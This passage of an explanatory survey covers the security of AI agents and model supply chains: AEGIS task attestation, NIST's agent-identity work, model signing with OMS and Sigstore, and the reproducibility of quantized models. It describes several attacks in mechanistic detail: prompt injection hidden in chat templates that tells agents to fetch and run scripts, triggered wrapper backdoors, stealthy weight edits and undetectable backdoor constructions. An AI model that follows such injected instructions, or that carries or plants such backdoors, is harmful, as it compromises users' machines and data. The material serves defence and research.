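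### Holding an agent to its declared task

A second approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to detect agents that stray from their assigned tasks. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that does this on the high-performance computing clusters that scientists share. Agents on these clusters inherit their user's access to every project, and they read files that strangers may have written.

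Before an agent starts, AEGIS turns its task into a signed profile that sets out which folders, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may move. The profile is tied to that one task, so an attacker can't swap in a looser one. A monitor in the operating system then records each time the agent opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, cuts off its access to files, suspends it, or kills it and revokes its credentials. The verifier also checks activity across agents, because one hijacked agent can leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

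Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack on a real 256-core machine: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three of its trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. That figure mostly reflects the set-up, since the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With ten-second intervals, detection took five seconds. The verifier used under 0.055% of processor time with one-second intervals, but the monitoring made reads take 28% longer in a stress test that only read files.

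The agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected the activity. These amounts were small because the test payloads were tiny. At a gigabyte per second, an agent could send 500 megabytes in half a second.

Li and colleagues also replayed the attacks in a controlled version, switching off parts of AEGIS one at a time. Each time, exactly one attack got through. With all four specialised checks off and only the file path rules left, AEGIS caught nothing. The researchers read this as evidence that the checks complement one another, but it could equally mean that a fifth kind of attack, with no matching check, would get through. One of the four checks looks for known injection phrases, a method the researchers themselves criticise as easy to evade.

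AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is a small sample. The figures for hundreds of agents come from the controlled version, not a working cluster. The design also assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the machine's operating system, and its protection depends on the quality of the profile. AEGIS can measure how much an agent sends to its model provider but can't read the encrypted content, so an agent that leaks permitted data slowly, within its allowance, breaks no rule, and neither would Maya's false account number.

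### Tracking untrusted text, and asking a person

To catch the false account number, a system has to know where the number came from. The file service could label every supplier's invoice as untrusted, and anything the assistant derives from an invoice would inherit the label. The payment tool would then reject a payee account with that label and take the number from the company's own supplier register. This kind of tracking is one of five areas of interest in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper that opened NIST's project on agent identity. But once a model has read an untrusted document, nobody can be sure which of its later words the document influenced. The safe course is to label everything the model writes from then on, but an agent that reads mail all day would soon have only labelled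 data to work with.

The remaining option is to ask the user. Maya might notice a strange account number if the payment screen marked it as new. But agents ask often, and NIST warns that people who have to approve everything start to click "allow" without reading. Attackers have worn down users in a similar way with repeated login prompts. A request to the user can also be an attack. MCP lets a tool's server request more information from the user partway through a task, and a malicious server could use this to request a password, despite the protocol's warning against such requests. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions at the start, as one way to reduce the number of prompts. An approved plan wouldn't have helped Maya, since the assistant's actions would have stayed within it.

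### NIST's project so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems out of commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026. The center proposed applying existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, to agents inside companies. It also asked the public for input on hard questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can predict which actions it will need, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. The paper fed into a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that the initiative also promotes open protocols and research on agent security.

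Comments closed on 2 April. About 650 emails arrived, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this sort of work. Commenters disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, but more favoured adapting them. The centre also widened the project to include consumers' agents, which the concept paper had left for later. These agents are harder to deal with because a shop doesn't control a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

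The August post on borrowed logins came next, then a summary of the comments. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the log of its actions. To stop a confused deputy, NIST calls for combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and fixed decision rules. In Maya's case, this would block an injected order to mail out the payroll, but it would do less about a wrong number in a summary she had asked for. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet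 every principle.

NCCoE has since renamed the project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, because a September executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The project page offers the comment summary and a resource hub, and NCCoE accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The notice for a talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the demonstration as planned, and the practice guide with working examples is due after it.

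## Signing model files

An agent with tightly limited permissions can still do damage if someone has swapped the model it runs. Most organisations download large models from a hub such as Hugging Face rather than training their own. They often do this with a line of code that names only the publisher and the model, and they run whatever files arrive. If the publisher has signed the files, the organisation can check them without trusting the hub.

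### How the wrong files arrive

An attacker can replace a model at several points between training and use. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) covers tampering in transit, on the model hub and on the user's disk, and cites a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models. A compromised hub is the most serious case because one intruder could alter thousands of models and the hashes published beside them. After the July breach, Hugging Face had to review its systems to find out whether anyone had changed its public models.

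An attacker can replace a model on Hugging Face without breaking into anything. Model names there have two parts, the publisher's account and the model, and when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again. An attacker who registers it can upload a model under the old title, and every program that still uses the full name will download the attacker's model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack Model Namespace Reuse.

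A deleted model causes errors that somebody may notice. The danger is greater if the publisher moved the model to a new account before deleting the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

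Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models for deployment. Both still listed models whose publishers had gone. On each service, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers, and deployed it. This gave them access to the environment serving the model, though on Google's service it was a container with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment, but that doesn't protect people who fetch models by name from elsewhere.

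The simplest remedy is to pin the version. Each version in a repository has an identifier computed from its contents, which a program can use to request that exact version. If an attacker has recreated the repository with different files, the request fails. But somebody has to choose a new pin for every update, and the identifier doesn't show who published the version. With a signature, the user can accept a new version because it comes from the same publisher as the last one.

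### A signed list of files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for model signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to sign models of any size and format.

A model is usually a folder. It contains the weights, often split over several files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model reads) and sometimes scripts. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from two releases and every signature would still be valid. OMS therefore uses one signature for the whole folder:

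1. The signing program hashes every file. It can hash a very large file in chunks, so that several processors share the work.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. This list is the manifest. The program writes it in a fixed form, so that the same folder always produces the same text.
3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature also covers a label for the type of document, so nobody can pass the manifest off as some other kind of signed statement.
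4. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with the certificate or other material that a user needs to check the signature.

The bundle is a separate file that travels with the model, and the model files themselves don't change.

Verification reverses the signing steps. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking the signer's identity first. The user's software reads the identity from the bundle and looks it up in the organisation's policy, which might accept the release accounts of four or five AI companies. If the policy accepts the signer, the software checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

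Suppose a publisher signs a folder of three files, and an attacker who controls a download site alters one of them and adds a fourth. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7b1e… | 7b1e… | Match |
| config.json | c04a… | c04a… | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | 91d3… | e8f6… | Altered |
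| load_model.py | Not listed | 5a27… | Unlisted |

The signature is still valid because the attacker hasn't changed the manifest. The third file fails because its hash differs from the one listed. The manifest has no hash for the fourth file, so the verifier needs a rule that rejects unlisted files. This rule is important when the extra file is a script. CoSAI also allows users to check only the files they need, which makes sense when a hub offers the same weights in several formats, but then the software must load only the files it has checked.

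The attacker could instead edit the manifest to show e8f6 and list the fourth file. All the hashes would then match, but the signature would fail. If the attacker signed the new manifest with their own key, the signature would also be valid, and only the check on the signer's identity would catch the change. The attacker could also delete the bundle so that the model looks like the many that were never signed, which works on any user whose policy accepts unsigned models.

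Signing protects users from a hub that alters a model only if they know which signer to expect, although CoSAI says it removes that risk completely. The OMS verification command requires the signer's identity, and a user who copies it from the hub's page lets the hub choose whom to trust. A compromised hub can also keep offering an old version with a known fault, since the publisher's signature on it is still valid.

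### Signing without a long-lived key

A publisher can make an OMS signature with an ordinary private key, but then has to keep that key safe for years. Sigstore offers what it calls keyless signing, in which a key exists only for as long as it takes to sign. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this as the default for models. It works like this:

1. An engineer or an automated training job logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a signed token that states who they are.
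2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the login identity for a short time.
3. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. It records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, and the log returns a proof that the entry is there.

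The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model. The signature can still be verified, because the log entry shows that it existed while the certificate was valid.

The proof relies on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair values together:

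root = H( H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)) )

To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies H(*d*) and the combined value for *a* and *b*. The user hashes *c*, combines the hash with these two values and checks that the result equals the signed root. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log with a billion entries contains about 30 hashes.

| | Long-lived key | Keyless signing |
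|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | A copy of the key | Control of the login account or training job |
| What the user must know | The publisher's public key or root certificate | The publisher's login identity and its provider |
| Where misuse shows up | Perhaps nowhere, until someone finds a forged file | In the log |
| Connection needed to sign | None | To the identity provider, certificate authority and log |

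The log makes signatures visible, so a company that watches for entries under its name can detect a rogue insider signing models as the company. The log doesn't stop the insider from releasing those models, though the Sigstore project says it does. An organisation that doesn't want to publish its signing activity can run a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't watch the log.

The SolarWinds attackers got into the company's build system and altered the software before SolarWinds signed it. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but the key had not leaked, and SolarWinds would have signed the same malware with a short-lived key. CoSAI's advice to sign as soon as training ends is more relevant, because it leaves an insider less time to tamper with the files.

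Keyless signing would help against Unit 42's attack, since registering an old Hugging Face name doesn't give the attacker the former publisher's login. This protection can fail if the login is tied to an email address at the company's own domain and the company lets the domain expire. The domain's new owner may then be able to receive mail at that address and use it to open an account.

### What the manifest leaves out

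A signature protects only the files on the list, and publishers may be tempted to list only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) presents an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and instead uses a metadata file of settings and a wrapper, the script that builds the prompt and formats the answer.

The wrapper contains an inconspicuous piece of text, the marker, and the metadata contains two codes, *a* and *h*. Each time the wrapper runs, it tests whether

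HMAC<sub>*k*</sub>(marker) = *a* and SHA-256(N(*W*)) = *h*

HMAC is a message authentication code, *k* is the attacker's secret key, *W* is the text of the wrapper, and N removes comments and extra spaces. The wrapper changes the model's answer if both conditions hold and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A reviewer who opens the metadata finds two meaningless strings, and one who reads the wrapper might well mistake the test for a security check.

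Arif and colleagues tried this with 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. On the five models in their main test, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers with no defence, and in 75% to 82% when they signed the weights but not the wrapper and metadata. This drop isn't evidence that partial signing stops some attacks, because a signature on the weights can't affect an unsigned script. They attribute the figures below 100% to the way answers were displayed, parsed and filtered.

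The attack is also demanding because someone has to put the secret key into the victim's settings. The wrapper needs the key when it runs, and the published files don't include it. A cruder script with no key would be easier to spot but also easier to use.

Arif and colleagues say that signing the whole package blocks the attack because any change to the wrapper or metadata causes a hash mismatch. This works if the attacker makes the change after the publisher signs. But in their scenario, a malicious developer repackages and re-uploads a model, and could sign the complete package. The user would then have to notice that the signer was not the original publisher.

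Chat templates need the same attention. A chat template is a small program that formats a conversation the way a model expects, so whoever writes it can add instructions to every prompt. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, the template is inside the model file, so the file's hash covers it. Other formats often keep it in a separate file, which the publisher has to remember to list.

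Pillar Security (2025) found that a hub's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. In June 2025, Pillar, which sells AI security products, told Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Pillar says they did not class this as a flaw in their platforms and left users to vet their own models.

### Checking at the moment of loading

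Even a complete check doesn't protect a model from later changes. If a program verifies a model on Monday and loads it on Friday, anyone who can write to the disk has four days to change it. CoSAI recommends verifying the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it.

The gap can be much shorter than that. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Some models come with their own code, which the library should refuse to run unless the user agrees. In 2026 Zafran Security disclosed several ways around this safeguard. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains, the library fetched a model in two requests and ran its check after the first. One attack changed the repository between the two requests, an interval of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. Others didn't depend on timing,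 because the check and the loader read different things.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) quotes the researchers' broader complaint that people treat files from AI repositories as passive data when some can run. That check didn't involve signatures, but a signature check has the same weakness if the program verifies one copy of a file and then loads another.

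Checking a model every time it loads takes time, because the computer has to read and hash the whole model. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes.

The Sentry system hashes the weights after they reach the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, which leaves hardly any gap between checking the weights and using them. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes (about a million for GPT2-XL), hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Hashing in parallel uses the GPU's ability to do thousands of things at once, which a standard hash wastes because it works through a file from beginning to end.

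The best version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The top figure is for SHA-3, a newer family of hash algorithms. SHA-256 gained less, up to 30 times on the main test card and 52 times on a data-centre card, because modern processors have special instructions for it. One version of Sentry first copied all the weights into a single block, which doubled the memory needed. The best version hashed them in place and needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL.

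These comparisons somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage. The baseline hashed the model as one stream on a machine with 64 processor cores, although OMS can already hash files and chunks in parallel. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, is tiny by current standards. A model spread over many GPUs would need its hashes combined across machines, which Gan and Ghodsi didn't measure. Sentry works only on NVIDIA hardware, and because it hashes the loaded weights, the templates and scripts need a separate check.

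### Malware with a valid signature

Sigstore issues a certificate to anyone who can log in, including people who publish malware. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a summary of that report, traces the models to two accounts.

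The first account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models people expected to appear soon. The other two held "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models never reads. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them and the models began to open every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into Windows, it would unpack and start the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

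The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template in its three models inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This is prompt injection from inside the model file. It works only if the agent has permission to run commands.

"Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is too strong, since loading the files did no harm by itself and Mir2k's earlier downloads lacked the trigger. Five models in 3.27 million may also be an undercount, because the scan examined 572,184 chat templates and searched model files for hidden data, and neither test would reveal a fault trained into the weights.

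Mir2k could have signed both versions of its models, and both signatures would have been valid. Pinning the first version would have kept out the malicious template but not the hidden program. A policy that accepted only known publishers would have rejected the account, which was days old, but people who look for uncensored models from strangers are unlikely to have such a policy.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of timdedid's models still available that day on Ollama, another service for distributing models, with 173 downloads. The SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched the one in Düzgün's analysis, so KIberblick could identify the model without downloading it. Hashes can identify a known bad file under a new name, regardless of who signed it.

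Other attackers impersonate well-known publishers. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. The account was named Open-OSS instead of openai, the description was nearly identical, and an added script installed software that stole data from Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the count to make the model look trustworthy. A verifier set to expect OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy, but someone who mistook Open-OSS for an OpenAI account might have accepted a signature from Open-OSS.

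### Who signs models

In a 2023 count, only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or about 0.2%, had signed commits. A signed commit covers one change to a repository rather than a complete model, as an OMS signature does, but the figure shows how rare any kind of signing was. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers have already exploited some of the resulting risks, and proposes Sigstore as a remedy.

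There seems to be no newer count for the whole of Hugging Face. The clearest sign of progress is that NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. Signatures protect customers only if they are checked, and CoSAI gives no figure for how many customers check them.

Sigstore's developers want to make both steps automatic. Training software would sign a model when saving it, and hubs would verify the signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Users could then check the signature themselves or trust the hub's result, though trusting the hub brings back the dependence that signing was meant to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which may soon give the company a chance to try this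 on a larger scale.

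## Proving how a model was trained and converted

A signature on a model folder shows who published the files. A bank that wants to use the model may also need to know what data it was trained on, whether it was built from somebody else's model, and whether its advertised test score is real. The publisher can sign statements about these too, but the bank then has to work out which ones it can check.

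### Claims about a model

CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. In an integrity claim, the signer gives the model's hash. In a provenance claim, the signer states that a certain process made the model from certain inputs. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. All three end with the phrase "as attested by identity A".

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, an organisation signs the finished model as a single opaque object. At level 2, it links signatures, so a fine-tuned model's signature refers to the signed model it came from. At level 3, it adds structured statements about training and testing, and software checks these against the organisation's rules before the model may run. The software could reject a model trained on an unapproved dataset. CoSAI expects suppliers at different levels to work together for some time, which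 means many chains will have gaps.

According to CoSAI, users can believe an attestation if its signature is valid, and can stop trusting the signer if a claim turns out to be false. But outsiders may never discover that a claim about training data is false, because they seldom see the data.

### A chain from dataset to fine-tuned model

Software engineers already have formats for such claims. The in-toto statement that holds a model's manifest can also include the signer's assertions about the files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines an assertion for builds that records the build process, its settings, its inputs and the system that ran it. An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, base model and other components, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format.

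Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a lab's model to summarise letters. The chain could look like this:

| Signed statement | Signer | What others can check with hashes | What rests on the signer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset D consists of these files | Data supplier | Their copy of D is the one listed | Where the text came from |
| Training on D produced checkpoint B | AI lab | B is the file they have, and D is the supplier's dataset | That the lab used D and nothing else |
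| Fine-tuning B on letters L produced model F | Hospital | F is the file they run, and B is the lab's checkpoint | That F came from B, and that L contained no patients' names |
| F scores 91% on test S | Hospital | F and S are the files named | The score, until someone reruns the test |

The hashes link every step, so nobody can later swap in another dataset or checkpoint without causing a mismatch. But a document containing the hashes of D and B shows only that the lab put them there. SLSA's higher levels help a little because the build service signs the record instead of the developer, but a lab that trains on its own cluster usually runs that service too.

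Outsiders can test whether one model came from another by comparing their outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same random prompts to a model, its suspected parent and several unrelated models, and counted how often the model's next word matched each of the others'. If it matched the suspected parent's significantly more often than any unrelated model's, the model probably came from that parent. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise the models' origins.

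### The converted files that people run

The chain of provenance often ends one step before the file on the user's computer. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so people who run models at home usually download a quantized version in the GGUF format, with around four bits per weight. The company that trained the model may have signed the original weights, but a third party usually makes the quantized file.

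One way to check a converted file is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Debian, a Linux distribution, does this with ordinary software, and testers who rebuild its packages get identical files for over 96% of them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how far this is possible for quantized models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no model weights. They searched for each remaining model's full-precision weights, any calibration data used in the conversion, the version of the conversion software, and details of the computer and compiler that had built it. None of the 198 repositories had all of these.

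This result measures record-keeping and doesn't imply that the files are corrupt or impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The model cards (the description pages) could have supplied this information, but only 19 named the software release and none named the compiler or processor type. In 148 repositories, the software and environment record was the only thing missing. It is still possible to reproduce some files by guessing the environment, as Liu and Tsai did for at least three of the 198. For another 44, they did not establish that the environment matters.

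They then tried to remake eight files from four of the repositories, all by one unusually open publisher. The table shows how many tensors (blocks of weights) matched exactly on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs:

| Model | Tensors | 4-bit file: card alone | 4-bit file: with full recipe | 8-bit file: card alone | 8-bit file: with full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
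| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 | 339 | 339 |

The cards listed a standard preset, but for the three Qwen3.5 models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the preset does. A verifier can copy these choices from the header of the published file. With the recipe and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit. The eighth was made with an older release of the software, which compiles differently depending on the build machine's processor. None of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced that file.

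The compiler setting matters because it can affect rounding. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one operation and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the processor rounds twice, because 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and 0.0088 if it rounds once. A quantizer does many such sums to choose a scale for each block of weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change the choice and therefore the stored numbers.

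The default build for Arm processors, such as those in recent Macs, combined the operations, while the default x86 build didn't. The two builds produced different files for three of the four formats tested. Turning the combined operation off made the files identical in all four formats and had no measurable effect on quality. A developer had already found the cause and proposed the change to llama.cpp, the main conversion program, but the proposal was still open in September.

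Some conversions also use an "importance matrix", a file of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text (calibration data). Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. Using their version changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the final file, so the publisher has to supply the original matrix with its hash.

### Why a signature on the quantized file is not enough

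The converter could sign the quantized file, but so could a converter who has added a backdoor. The model maker's signature covers only the original file, which has different bytes, and nothing connects the two files unless someone repeats the conversion.

If honest conversions can differ, the verifier also has to decide which differences are suspicious. Liu and Tsai tried to do this statistically with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Changing a compiler setting altered 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering changed each affected weight by about 20 times as much, so a test could detect it once it affected between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much the verifier knew about the original environment. At the upper end of that range, an attacker could make about two million edits without being detected.

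Liu and Tsai showed that a careful attacker can change a model's output by altering only the row of numbers that represents a single word. They changed the entries by steps too small for the test to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts and evaded every statistic they had proposed, so they recommend exact comparison.

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of what went into the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log. SLSA allows these details but doesn't require them, and neither do the other specifications Liu and Tsai examined. One draft standard records the permitted error for each layer, but a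 targeted edit could stay within that limit.

Even an exact match verifies only the conversion. A malicious publisher can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, and anyone who repeats the conversion honestly will produce the same harmful file.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Verifiers can repeat a quantization on an ordinary computer, but repeating the training of a large model could cost millions of dollars, so they check samples of the training run instead.

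*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save regular checkpoints and record which data they used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the updates and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match because different hardware rounds differently. The scheme relied on the assumption that forging such a record for a stolen model would take as much computation as training it.

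*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge training records with much less computation than training the model, using a method similar to the one attackers use to fool image classifiers. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different verification settings. It also showed that the assumptions behind a secure version depend on open problems in learning theory, so adjusting the verification tolerance is unlikely to make the scheme secure.

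Later schemes make the trainer commit to the training record before learning which parts the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a hash of the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data), and a random number generated only afterwards selects the segments to re-run. This stops a trainer from doing honest work only on the segments that will be checked. The verifier must still allow some tolerance when comparing the re-run results with the checkpoints.

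Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the tolerance. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). The training software does every sum in a fixed order and rounds identically on NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips and on ordinary processors. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on one consumer machine and should get the same bits.

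Training this way cost about five times as much as normal. The run has roughly 85,000 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few each. It matters that they cover every step, because an attacker can plant a backdoor with a small number of examples. The project is meant to remove the need for trust, but it depends on a proprietary arithmetic library.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept less certainty for a much lower price. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the records in a signed chain and repeats a random 1% of the updates. It made training at most 19% slower for a model of 2.02 billion parameters. If a trainer cheats in *k* updates, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is

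1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>

which is 95% for 300 updates but only about 10% for ten. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run and detected nearly all those large enough to poison a model. An attacker who managed to concentrate the poison in a few updates would have much better odds.

The scheme also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. The scheme relies heavily on this assumption because the trainer controls everything else on the machine. Special hardware could do the program's job instead.

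An older approach, proofs of training data, uses the fact that models briefly fit examples they were just trained on better than others. A verifier with the checkpoints can therefore test whether the model saw the declared data in the declared order. Liu and Sharma found that this approach was poor at detecting extra, undeclared data, the most important case for poisoning.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

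A trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the declared steps on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. Nobody would have to repeat the training to check this. The verifier still learns the training method, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and companies often keep that secret.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the trainer has to prove every forward pass, backward pass and weight update. *zkDL* (2023) takes under a second to prove each update to a network of 10 million parameters, according to Liu and Sharma. Another system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes per update on VGG-11, an old image classifier. At that rate, proving 85,000 updates would take almost two and a half years, and modern language models are far larger than VGG-11.

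Fine-tuning is more manageable because the trainer often leaves the large model fixed and trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point and notes that a trainer can combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the proof fails if the trainer uses an unapproved example, skips an update or changes a setting.

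*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest model in this area, at 13 billion parameters, but its proof concerns the model's test score rather than how the model was trained or converted. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves what the model scored. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model of that size, and checking took under half a second. In CoSAI's terms, this supports a property claim. It doesn't establish provenance, because a stolen model would pass with the same score.

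### Backdoors that nobody can find

Even if a bank could verify every step from dataset to final file, the model could still contain a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank and later sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. They prove two results about such backdoors.

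One construction uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The trainer adds a circuit that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. The bank can test the model as often as it likes, but without the private key it can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as nearly all cryptography does. However, someone who inspects the weights might notice the circuit, because the construction doesn't hide it.

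The other backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the classifier's answer is the sign of

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>))

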